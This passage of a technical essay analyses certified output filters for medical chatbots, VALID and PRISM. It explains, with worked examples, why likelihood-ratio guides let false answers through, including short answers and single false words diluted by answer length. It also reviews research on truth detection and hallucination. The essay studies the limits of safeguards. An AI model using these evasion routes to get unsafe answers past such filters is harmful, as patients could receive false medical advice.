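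The general model $L$ does take the question as input, but this doesn't help the filter reject false answers, because an answer passes more easily when $L$ gives it a low probability. The patient's only protection is that $L$ seldom generates "Once a day" after a question about methotrexate.

The certificate needs a $G(y)$ that no prompt can change, so trying to fix this problem by showing the guide the question would destroy the certificate. After "Repeat after me", a guide that read prompts might give any text a probability close to 1, and the certified limit would then be above 1 at any ordinary threshold.

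Emde and colleagues propose a different remedy, fine-tuning $L$ to be as explicit as possible and to repeat the question's key word in its answer. For example, "You should shower once a year" contains "shower", a word to which a guide trained on tax documents would assign a low probability. Zhang and colleagues, whose guides also aren't given the question, repeat the proposal but say that it may only partly solve the problem. They leave the development of a certificate that takes the question into account to future work. Neither group tested the fine-tuning proposal.

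The remedy makes sense for keeping a chatbot on topic, but it only partly addresses truth. "Take methotrexate once a day" is false on its own, so an operator could put it in the forbidden set. But every word in it is ordinary in medical text, and the guide would need information about the correct dose to reject it. A user could also undo the training by asking for an answer in three words. If "Once a year." has four tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 0.05, as it does for on-topic text, the answer's certified limit at $k = 2$ is about 0.0016, which is far too loose to be useful. When Emde and colleagues tested answers written by $L$, they concentrated on those with at least ten tokens to remove ambiguous ones, reasoning that modern language models rarely write anything shorter. That is usually true, but the results therefore provide little evidence about short answers, where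 the missing question matters most.

### What PubMedQA@ε measures

The benchmark PubMedQA@ε looks at first like a test of correctness under a certificate. PubMedQA's test set has 1,000 items, each with some background text, a research question, a label ("yes", "no" or "maybe") and a correct answer written out at length. Emde and colleagues put each item through two separate checks:

- $L$ reads the background and the question, and the option to which it gives the highest probability counts as its choice. The check is whether this matches the label.
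- The filter receives the correct long answer from the dataset, at a threshold that gives the certificate $\epsilon$. The check is whether it accepts.

An item scores only if it passes both. The filter therefore never judges an answer that $L$ wrote, and never receives a false one.

| | No certificate | $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, in Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
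| VALID, in Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-BC, in Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Without a certificate, $L$ chose the wrong option for 26.6% of the questions in the original experiment. In a real conversation, $L$ would be most likely to write something false on these questions, and a filter that could recognise falsehoods would be most useful there. The benchmark marks all of them as failures regardless of what the filter would do, so a filter that rejected every false answer would get the same score as one that accepted them all, provided both accepted the same correct answers.

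If the domain is defined by topic, this is not a defect. Emde and colleagues wanted to measure how much useful medical advice an operator loses by demanding a certificate, and the benchmark does that well. But it would be a mistake to read 66.7% as the accuracy of a system that has been checked for falsehoods. The same caution applies to PRISM-BC, a guide that Zhang and colleagues trained to classify answers as medical or not. Its score shows that it accepted nearly all the correct answers to questions that $L$ got right, but a guide that also accepted nearly all the false answers could have scored just as well.

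Emde and colleagues applied the same procedure to medical and related questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, and the results were much worse. The score was 37.1% at $\epsilon = 1$, where the certificate guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at $10^{-10}$. They found that the guide scored many of the exam answers like PubMedQA's, but scored a long tail of them more like off-topic text. Some of these refusals may be fair, since the selection included high-school chemistry and psychology. But refusing a correct answer about anatomy or clinical medicine is a mistake on either reading of "domain". The guide had learned a boundary closer to "resembles PubMedQA" than to "is about medicine", let alone "is acceptable medical advice".

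### Why the two VALID scores differ

Zhang and colleagues don't explain the large gap between the two sets of VALID scores. The scores differ because the filter accepted far fewer correct long answers in the rerun. Among the questions that $L$ got right, the filter accepted about 91% of these answers at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ in the original experiment and 44% in the rerun. At $10^{-10}$, the figures are 65% and less than 1%. The general model isn't the cause, since both groups used Llama-3 and their scores without a certificate are within a point of each other.

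The most likely explanation is the off-topic sample used to set the threshold. For a given $\epsilon$, Emde and colleagues lower $k$ until the worst text in their sample meets the limit. Their sample was SQuAD without its medical topics and ambiguous answers. Zhang and colleagues don't say which sample they used for this benchmark. Their own off-topic data combined SQuAD with replies from ChatGPT and synthetic replies from a Llama model. They used VALID itself to remove medical texts from the synthetic replies and warn that some may remain, but they don't mention doing this for the ChatGPT replies.

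A single medical answer left in the sample could force the filter to be much stricter. In the ten-token example, a certificate of $10^{-10}$ allows a $k$ of 3.3 if C is the worst text in the sample. If the sample also contains a stray text as probable as A, $k$ has to fall to 1. The filter would then refuse every answer to which $L$ gives, on average, more than twice the guide's probability per token, including many confident, correct answers.

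Long replies could have the same effect even if they aren't medical. Zhang and colleagues found that the original VALID guide separated medical from off-topic text best at a $k$ of 4.8. At that threshold, a text's certified limit *grows* with its length whenever the guide gives its tokens an average probability above about 0.036. A few hundred words of plain, predictable English might push the limit past 1, and $k$ would then have to be lowered. This would fit the weak certificates they got for VALID on real chatbot conversations.

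A different guide could also have contributed to the difference. Emde and colleagues have released two for medicine, one trained on PubMedQA's own answers and one trained on answers from Llama-3, and Zhang and colleagues say only that they used the public version. But the benchmark's long answers come from PubMedQA, so it isn't clear why a guide trained on those answers would accept fewer of them. Running both guides against both off-topic samples would probably show whether the choice of guide mattered.

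## How a likelihood score lets a false answer through

Even an operator who puts answer B in the forbidden set has to hope that the filter refuses it. A short argument suggests that it usually won't:

1. The guide's score measures how usual a text is for the subject.
2. A false answer can differ from a true one by a single word.
3. The filter averages its score over the whole answer.
4. So the false word seldom moves the average past the threshold.

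The second step follows from A and B, which differ only in the words "reduces" and "raises". The third follows from VALID's rule, because comparing the log-likelihood ratio with $kN$ is the same as comparing its average per token with $k$. Establishing the first and last steps requires numbers.

### One false word in ten tokens

In the invented ten-token example, A scored 10 bits against a limit of 20. If $G$ again gives "raises" half the probability of "reduces", the nine shared tokens add 1 bit each and "raises" adds 2, so B scores 11 bits and the filter releases it.

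The filter would reject B only if "raises" added more than 11 bits by itself. For that, $G$ would have to assign "raises" a probability below about 0.00005, over 1,000 times lower than that of "reduces". This is unlikely, because medical texts often discuss things that raise the risk of a heart attack.

The score also depends on what $L$ makes of the false word:

| Answer | $L$'s probability for the verb | $G$'s probability for the verb | Ratio for the whole answer | Decision at 20 bits |
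|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("reduces") | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 bits | accept |
| B ("raises"), $L$ has no preference | 0.1 | 0.025 | 11 bits | accept |
| B, $L$ doubts it | 0.01 | 0.025 | 7.7 bits | accept |
| B, $L$ is confidently wrong | 0.5 | 0.025 | 13.3 bits | accept |
| B, $G$ finds it extremely odd | 0.1 | 0.00004 | 20.3 bits | reject |

The third row looks like a mistake, but it isn't. When $L$ finds the false word unlikely, B passes *more* easily than A, because the filter only objects to answers that $L$ finds much more probable than $G$ does. In general,

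$$\text{ratio}(B) - \text{ratio}(A) = \log_2 \frac{G(A)}{G(B)} - \log_2 \frac{L(A|x)}{L(B|x)}.$$

The first term measures how strongly $G$ favors the true answer, and the second measures how strongly $L$ does. B gets the worse score only if $G$ favors the true answer more strongly than $L$ does. In the medical system, $L$ was far larger than $G$, so $L$ probably favored the true answer more strongly on many medical facts.

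In the third row, $L$ writes B only a tenth as often as A, so the patient is fairly safe, but the filter does not contribute to that safety. The fourth row is more dangerous because $L$ will often write B. The score moves in the right direction there, but by only 3.3 bits when it needed to move by more than 10.

With the same two models, the filter would make all these decisions even if aspirin did raise the risk of a second heart attack.

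### Dilution by length

In a 100-token answer with the same averages, A scores 100 bits against a limit of 200, and changing one word raises the score to 101. The filter would reject the false version only if $G$ assigned the false word a probability about $10^{30}$ times lower than the true one. More false words would raise the score further, but the limit grows with the answer's length, so rejection depends on the proportion of false words rather than their number.

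Emde and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn a more flexible relation between length and threshold. That might help them sort subjects better, but one bit in a hundred would still be hard to detect.

How often a false word changes the filter's decision depends on how close real answers are to the threshold. The filter accepts A and rejects B only when A passes by a smaller margin than the amount by which the false word changes the score. Emde and colleagues report how many genuine medical answers passed, but not how many passed narrowly, so "seldom" in the fourth step is an inference. It is a reasonable one given the scale of the scores. When Zhang and colleagues retrained VALID's guide on different amounts of medical text, the best threshold for the same test answers ranged from 4.8 bits per token with 200,000 training examples to 8.4 with 5,000. By comparison, changing "reduces"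 to "raises" moves the average of a ten-token answer by 0.1.

### What likelihoods pick up

The first step of the argument is a little too strong, because true statements tend to be more common than false ones. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored about 48,700 short true and false statements in eight languages with 12 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Perplexity separated true from false with an AUC of 0.72 in English. The average over all eight languages was 0.64, and the AUC for Hindi was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

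So likelihood does contain some information about truth. But these were short statements of a single fact, which is the easiest case for an average, and the models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, many times more than VALID's guide. Srey and colleagues also measured each statement's probability after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones, then took the difference. This cancels much of the effect of wording. The AUC rose to 0.78 in English and 0.69 overall, which suggests that wording had been obscuring part of the signal.

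*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, in which truth and word association favor different sentences. It gave 35 language models pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In one pair, either a guest or a medication discovers the cure for a disease. A guest is an unlikely discoverer and a medication an impossible one, but "medication" fits the topic. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the possible sentence was also the typical one, such as a doctor discovering the cure.

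No model in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters scored above chance on the hard pairs at any point in training. The test was small (154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones), and it used only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. But it closely resembles the filter's problem, because the wrong word in a false medical answer is usually a medical word, while a true answer in unusual language, such as D, has words that fit the topic less well.

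Adding "not" to a statement also reverses its meaning while barely changing its wording. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the probabilities of two next words, one right for each prompt, such as "frog" and "mammal".

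| | Range over six models |
|---|---|
| Right word more probable, without "not" | 92–97% |
| Right word more probable, with "not" | 45–58% |
| "Not" shifted the odds towards the right word | 95–98% |

Adding "not" nearly always shifted the models' predictions in the right direction, but about half the time the shift was too small to change which word was more likely. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' late layers, which promoted words associated with the negated one. Switching off some of these layers' attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier words, raised Llama-3.1's score on negated prompts from 51% to 68%. A filter with a fixed threshold has the same problem as the unmodified models, because a false word can lower the score without lowering it enough for the filter to reject the answer.

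Newer and larger models have related trouble. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the question correctly without the "not", it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71% of cases (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5). Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally. Few people would ask such odd questions, and Yoon and colleagues measured the models' answers, not how they scored a finished text. Still, the result makes it hard to blame the weakness on small or old models alone.

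*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that negating a collection of true and false statements left their average perplexity unchanged. This is weaker evidence against using perplexity to detect truth than it seems, because negation makes the true statements false and the false ones true. If the collection has about as many of each, the average would stay the same even if perplexity tracked truth perfectly.

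None of these studies used VALID's guide. Zhang and colleagues did, in a test of subject rather than truth. They had a language model write 100 maths problems disguised as medical stories. At its best threshold, VALID let 14% of them through and refused 17% of genuine medical answers. With ordinary maths questions, both rates were about 6%. Medical wording thus made off-topic text harder to detect, as the first step of the argument predicts. (Some of the disguised problems were dosage calculations, which a health service might be happy for its chatbot to answer.)

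### Errors of more than one word

Real errors are often longer than the one in B. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses in which people marked the unsupported passages. The median marked passage was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. If the guide gave each of those tokens a low probability, a false passage would be much easier to catch than a single false word.

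Usually only the first token of a false passage has a low probability. Snel and Oh found that measures of a model's uncertainty separated that token from sound text with an AUC close to 0.8, but later tokens with an AUC only slightly above 0.5. Once the wrong name is in the text, what follows is easy to predict. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an extreme example, where "Harry Potter" appears in the answer to a question about Obama. Llama-3-8B gave the name a probability near zero, but from "philosopher" onwards it gave each token a probability near one. A longer false name can therefore raise an answer's average score.

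The filter already penalizes an answer more for having several separate errors, as it should, but the effect is small at these settings. Even if $G$ halved its probability for all ten tokens of A, the ratio would only reach 20 bits, which the filter still accepts. The filter is more likely to refuse D. Suppose D also has ten tokens, and $L$ gives each of them 0.1 because the user writes in the same style. Suppose $G$ gives 0.001 to each of the five odd spellings ("lil", "asprin", "2nd", "hart" and "likly") and 0.05 to each of the other tokens. D then scores 38 bits, and the filter refuses it.

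### Scoring the most surprising token

If averaging hides the false word, the filter could instead apply its limit to the highest single-token ratio. In the example, every token of A has a ratio of 1 bit and "raises" in B has a ratio of 2, so a limit of 1.5 bits per token separates A from B at any length. The certificate would still hold, because if no token's ratio exceeds $k$, the total can't exceed $kN$.

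However, the new rule doesn't help when $L$ gives the false word a low probability. "Raises" has a probability of 0.01 under $L$ and 0.025 under $G$, so its ratio is negative and the highest ratio in B is the same as in A. The rule also rejects any true answer that contains one unusual word. Each odd spelling in D has a ratio of 6.6 bits, and a rare drug name in a perfectly spelt answer could have the same ratio.

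The filter wrongly refuses long answers most often, because they contain more tokens that might be unusual. If each token of a genuine answer has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the filter refuses about 10% of ten-token answers and 63% of 100-token ones.

Measurements of ordinary likelihood scores show both the gain and the cost. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, compared the average over the whole answer, the least probable token, and their own compromise, which is the least probable pair of neighbouring words. These are the AUCs for detecting false or unsupported answers:

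| Part of the answer scored | Short answers to questions | RAGTruth (899 responses) | FELM (847 open-ended responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, averaged | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Least probable token | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Least probable pair of words | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Scoring an answer by its least likely part helps a lot on short answers. On the other two collections, the least likely single token does worse than the average and no better than guessing, probably because rare but correct words outnumber the errors. Scoring pairs of tokens avoids some of these false alarms, but an AUC of 0.6 would still force an operator to refuse many good answers. VALID's guide would probably do worse on short answers than the models in that test, because those models could see the question.

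### Lowering the threshold

A stricter $k$ would also reject B in principle. A averages 1 bit per token and B averages 1.1, so a threshold of 1.05 accepts A and rejects B. If the answers were 100 tokens long, the threshold would have to lie between 1 and 1.01.

But genuine answers differ from one another by far more than A differs from B. When Zhang and colleagues tested the original VALID guide on answers that $L$ had written, the best threshold was 3.7 bits per token. At that threshold, the filter refused 9% of the good medical answers. It would refuse many more at a threshold near 1.

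Lowering $k$ would reject unusual answers first. In the example, D averages 3.8 bits per token, so the filter accepts it only if $k$ is at least 3.8. When $k$ is 3.8, B passes with 27 bits to spare. Any lower $k$ rejects D, but B still passes until $k$ falls below 1.1.

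## What a guide can learn about truth from true examples alone

The limits described so far are partly those of a weak guide. VALID's medical guide has 184 million parameters, and a better one might learn that aspirin lowers the risk of a second heart attack and give "raises" a very low probability. But for some facts, no guide trained on the same text could do better, however large.

### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

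*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen that pair. Spelling also follows patterns. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Anyone who hasn't read about that lunch can only guess. Birthdays are arbitrary too, since knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help you work out a new person's.

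A model can still get systematic facts wrong if it is badly suited to the task. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. A better guide could fix such mistakes. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, and spelling things out wouldn't have helped.

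Medicine contains both kinds of fact. Someone who knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin can infer that a patient with a severe penicillin allergy should avoid it, but they couldn't work out how many patients dropped out of a particular trial without looking it up. Aspirin's effect on second heart attacks is somewhere in between, because a reader who knew that aspirin hinders clotting could make a good guess.

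### The Is-It-Valid task

Kalai and colleagues study arbitrary facts through a task they call Is-It-Valid, where the goal is to sort true statements from false ones. Half of the statements come from an error-free training source, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

Any language model can attempt this. It computes the probability of a statement and calls the statement valid if the probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible falsehoods. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, then

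$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly. The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often the model's text scores above the threshold and how often text from the training source does.

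The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to sort a statement wrongly:

- The model may call a falsehood valid. Each falsehood makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the pile, but the model writes this one with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as much.
- The model may call a true statement false. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the training source, and so 10% of the pile. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must also write low-probability statements 20% of the time. True ones can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, so nearly all of it is false.

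A model is calibrated when its probabilities match real frequencies, and a small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would tend to correct the imbalance.

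Later training can break this link. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database and a calculator that answers a fixed set of questions and otherwise says "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated. They conclude that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only for models straight out of pretraining.

Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model, calibrated or not, will with high probability hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. The proof assumes that truths are rare among possible statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions make the result not very surprising, but they describe birthdays well.

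### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues call a fact a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data (not counting replies of "I don't know"). The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, $N$.

The share of a sample that appears only once is roughly the chance that the next draw will be something new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will be about people who aren't in the data. The birthdays that appear once, called singletons, are not themselves the errors, because a model can memorise them.

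The theorem on arbitrary facts says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday questions with correct answers, and 20 million of these are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is then 0.2, $2/K$ is 0.005 and the last term is 0.015. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises every date in the data and picks a random date for everyone else. It would almost certainly get no more than 20.1% wrong, so a cleverer method could do only slightly better.

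The guarantee needs a lot of data. With a million questions and the same singleton rate, it drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it disappears, because the last term alone is 0.9. It weakens because the proof is conservative, not because a smaller training set makes unseen birthdays easier to guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the *Nature* version, 2026) that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

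The theorem extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, which did not allow for prompts or for a model that declines to answer. They noted that their result gives no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts, or on facts that tend to appear more than once. For example, language models are notorious for inventing references to articles, but most real articles are listed in several places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might cause these errors instead.

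By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't excuse a guide that accepts answer B. Aspirin's benefit after a heart attack is in a great many medical texts, and a guide trained on enough of them could learn it. (Whether the guide's score would then move far enough to reject B is a separate problem.)

More training text therefore helps with well-known facts but may not help much with obscure ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appear exactly once even as the dataset grows, and that developers try to remove duplicates from training text.

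### A guide sorts answers but doesn't write them

A guide's own rate of false output doesn't matter, since users never see what it would write. The relevant quantity is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, its error on the sorting task. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues bound that error directly. With a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$,

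$$2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{6\ln(3N/\gamma)}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This formula doesn't contain $\delta$, so an uncalibrated guide does no better. The argument also applies to guides of any size or design, because it relies only on the fact that a guide's verdicts can't depend on information missing from its training data.

If a person's birthday isn't in the data, the guide has no information about it, so we can treat the right date as if it were drawn at random after training. By then, training has already fixed which of the 365 dates the guide would accept. If it would accept 300 of them, it has a 300/365, or 82%, chance of accepting the right date and the same chance of accepting a randomly chosen wrong date.

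True and false answers about unseen arbitrary facts pass at the same rate at every threshold, so the AUC for these facts is 0.5. An operator who wants to refuse no more than 10% of the true answers will have to release about 90% of the false ones.

VALID could do even worse than that, because it penalises answers to which $L$ gives high probability. If $L$'s training data included the person's birthday and the guide's didn't, the right date has the highest log-likelihood ratio, so VALID rejects it before any other date.

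It is unclear how much of medicine is like this. The medical guide learned from about 200,000 questions and answers on research papers, and many of the findings in them probably appear only once. But medical findings are less random than birthdays, so a guide that had learned about several drugs of one type could make a sensible guess about another. The formal bound is also weak for a dataset of this size. If each answer counts as one fact and $\gamma$ is 1%, the correction term is 0.24, so the bound is informative only if more than 24% of the facts are singletons. The argument about the 365 dates holds for any amount of data.

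### Detecting falsehoods from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, approach the problem without assuming that facts are random. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it, and a game between an adversary and a detector:

1. The adversary secretly picks one world from the list, and also picks the set of statements that some language model can write.
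2. It reveals the true statements of that world one at a time. It can choose any order but must get to each of them eventually.
3. After each statement, the detector guesses whether the model can write anything false. The detector knows the list of worlds, and can check whether a given statement is in the model's set.

The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its later guesses are right. It doesn't have to identify when it has reached that point.

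Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed on a given list if and only if a learner could work out, in the same sense, which world the adversary picked. E. Mark Gold introduced the learner's problem in 1967 as language identification in the limit, where a "language" is any set of strings.

The easy half of the proof is that a detector with access to the right world can check the model's statements against it one by one. For the other half, a learner takes each world that contains all the statements revealed so far and uses the detector to test whether a model that produced exactly that world's statements would ever err. A world is ruled out when the adversary reveals a true statement it lacks, or, if it contains every true statement plus some false ones, when the detector reports an error. The learner picks the first remaining world on the list.

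In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists of worlds allow identification. Each world on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its true statements. No smaller world on the list that lies inside it may contain the whole set. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) calls the tell-tale a finite "finger-print" and notes that even the regular languages, a simple class in computer science, fail the condition.

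Whole numbers can stand in for statements. Suppose the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner who always guesses "the multiples of the smallest number so far" will be right as soon as the adversary reveals the smallest number in the world. This list follows a pattern, and true examples are enough. (Karbasi and colleagues give it as an example of a list where detection is impossible. That is a slip, since the smallest number is a tell-tale, but their theorem doesn't depend on it.)

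Now suppose the possible worlds are "all numbers" and, for every number $n$, "all numbers except $n$". The model can write every number, so it is faultless in the first of these worlds and makes one error in each of the others. The adversary beats any detector as follows:

- It holds back 1 and reveals 2, 3, 4 and so on. The detector has to report an error at some point, because otherwise it fails if the world is "all numbers except 1".
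- As soon as the detector reports an error, the adversary reveals 1, holds back the next number it hasn't revealed, and continues.
- If it keeps doing this, every number eventually comes out. The world was "all numbers", the model was faultless, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

The detector fails because true examples can show that a world leaves out something true, but never that it includes something false. For example, seeing 51 rules out "all numbers except 51", but no true example rules out "all numbers". Similarly, a guide can read A a thousand times without seeing a text that marks B as false. B's absence is a hint that B is false, but rare truths are absent from the training text too.

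*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) tries to get round Gold's negative results by letting the learner give several guesses at once. On the list above, two guesses are enough: "all numbers" and "all numbers except the smallest one not yet revealed". But the model errs under one guess and not under the other, so this doesn't help the detector.

### Adding labelled falsehoods

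Karbasi and colleagues then change the game so that the adversary reveals every statement, true or false, with a correct label. A detector can then succeed on any countable list of worlds, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered.

The detector reports an error if and only if the model can write something the adversary has labelled false. If the model never errs, the detector never raises a false alarm. If the world is "all numbers except 51", the detector is wrong until it sees 51 labelled false, and is right from then on.

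This strategy amounts to keeping a blocklist. It learns nothing about 52 from the label on 51, and there is no limit to how many examples it may need before it gets the right answer. Karbasi and colleagues list as open questions how many false examples are needed and what effect mistaken labels have. For arbitrary facts, the number needed is probably large, because learning that someone was *not* born on 3 May leaves 364 possible dates and gives no information about anyone else's birthday.

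The theorem about correct examples is also limited, because it concerns whether a model *ever* errs, while a filter judges one answer at a time. A filter that releases only the statements it has already seen in true text needs no false examples. It would never release a falsehood and would eventually accept every true statement. It would be useless for a chatbot, which constantly writes new sentences, but its existence means the theorem doesn't prove that a guide trained on true text must release B. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore overstates the result by calling detection "provably impossible" for a detector that learns only from correct examples. Detection is impossible only for lists of worlds that fail Angluin's condition.

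Real filters can also tolerate some mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a detector that only has to report whether errors exceed some rate. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) similarly allowed errors in a related game, where an algorithm has to write true statements instead of detecting false ones. For every error rate above zero, they constructed a collection of worlds in which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. They also found a collection where the adversary can stop any algorithm from writing any true statements. Unlike the collections Karbasi and colleagues studied, these are too large for their worlds to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The results therefore don't transfer directly, but they suggest that tolerating errors makes some impossible tasks possible and not others.

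A few hundred labels can be enough to train a detector. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a test of several detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two detectors, both probes (small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations), came close to their best performance with 250 labelled examples, about 15% of the training set. Another did not reliably beat guessing with fewer than 500. The language model in this test had 70 billion parameters and had presumably already learned many of the relevant facts, so the labels only had to show the probes which activations go with falsehoods. VALID's guide started from random weights and had no such knowledge.

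### Off-topic examples and false examples

VALID's guide gets no labelled falsehoods, but its training text probably contains some unlabelled ones. Emde and colleagues trained the medical guide partly on $L$'s own answers to PubMedQA questions. $L$ picked the wrong option on about a quarter of the benchmark's questions, so some of its written answers were probably wrong too, and the guide learned to treat them as normal medical text. The theorems assume error-free examples, so the guide learns under somewhat worse conditions than they assume.

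An obvious improvement is to add negative examples, which are texts labelled as ones to reject, but the choice of examples matters a lot. Off-topic ones, like the tax advice in C, teach the guide to reject text that isn't about medicine without teaching it which medical statements are false.

For example, suppose we add the letters of the alphabet to the number game, with numbers standing for medical statements and letters for off-topic ones. Even if we tell the detector that every letter is false, it still fails, because the adversary can hold back one number at a time exactly as before.

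*Flood and Harvest* (2026), a study of how machines might generate valuable mathematics, contains a general result of this kind. A verifier does not change which collections a learner can identify if it gives negative examples only from outside some wider set containing the target, and none from the "grey zone" between that set and the target. For a health chatbot, the wider set would be everything that reads like medicine, and the grey zone would contain B.

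A learner can reject C by its vocabulary alone, but to accept A and reject B, it has to use the one word that differs. This distinction applies to the guides of Zhang and colleagues, who use negative examples but ask for ones unrelated to medicine.

Simply adding B to an ordinary guide's training text would make the guide worse, because it would learn to predict B. To use the label, the guide has to be a classifier, or its training has to penalise it for giving B a high probability. Even then, one labelled pair might help with similar claims about aspirin and clots, but it wouldn't help with claims about how often to take methotrexate.

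## Pretrained guides and the test on false medical answers

Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches in their method, PRISM ("PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification"). They trained three guides to give rejected texts a low probability and a fourth to classify texts outright. All four start from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a general language model with a billion parameters, whereas VALID's medical guide had 184 million and started from random weights. A pretrained guide starts out better able to tell true answers from false ones, because its original training text presumably included plenty about aspirin and heart attacks. That text presumably also included plenty about tax, so without further training the guide can't be expected to score tax advice worse than medical advice.

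The further training used 20,000 medical answers from PubMedQA and about as many off-topic ones. The off-topic set combined 5,800 answers from SQuAD, 6,800 ChatGPT replies from real conversations, and 6,800 replies that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote to synthetic prompts. Language models therefore wrote about 70% of the texts that the guides learned to reject.

### Four training objectives

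Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. PRISM-GA ("gradient ascent") uses the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}\big[\log G(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{off-topic}}\big[\log G(y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training answers of that kind. The first term falls when the guide gives medical answers a higher probability, and the second falls when it gives off-topic answers a lower one.

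The second term has no floor. Training can cut the probability of a piece of tax advice from $10^{-100}$ to $10^{-1000}$ and then to $10^{-10000}$, and the loss goes on falling. Researchers also use gradient ascent to make models forget things, and it can ruin the rest of the model in the process, a failure that *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls "catastrophic collapse". The remedy proposed there, NPO, gives PRISM-NPO its name. It replaces the second term with

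$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{off-topic}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{G(y)}{G_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $G_0$ is the reference model from which training starts and $\beta$ is a setting (0.1 in the main experiments). This term can't fall below zero, so the pressure fades as off-topic answers become less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, once an answer's probability has dropped by a factor of $10^{20}$, NPO pushes it down with only about 2% of the initial force.

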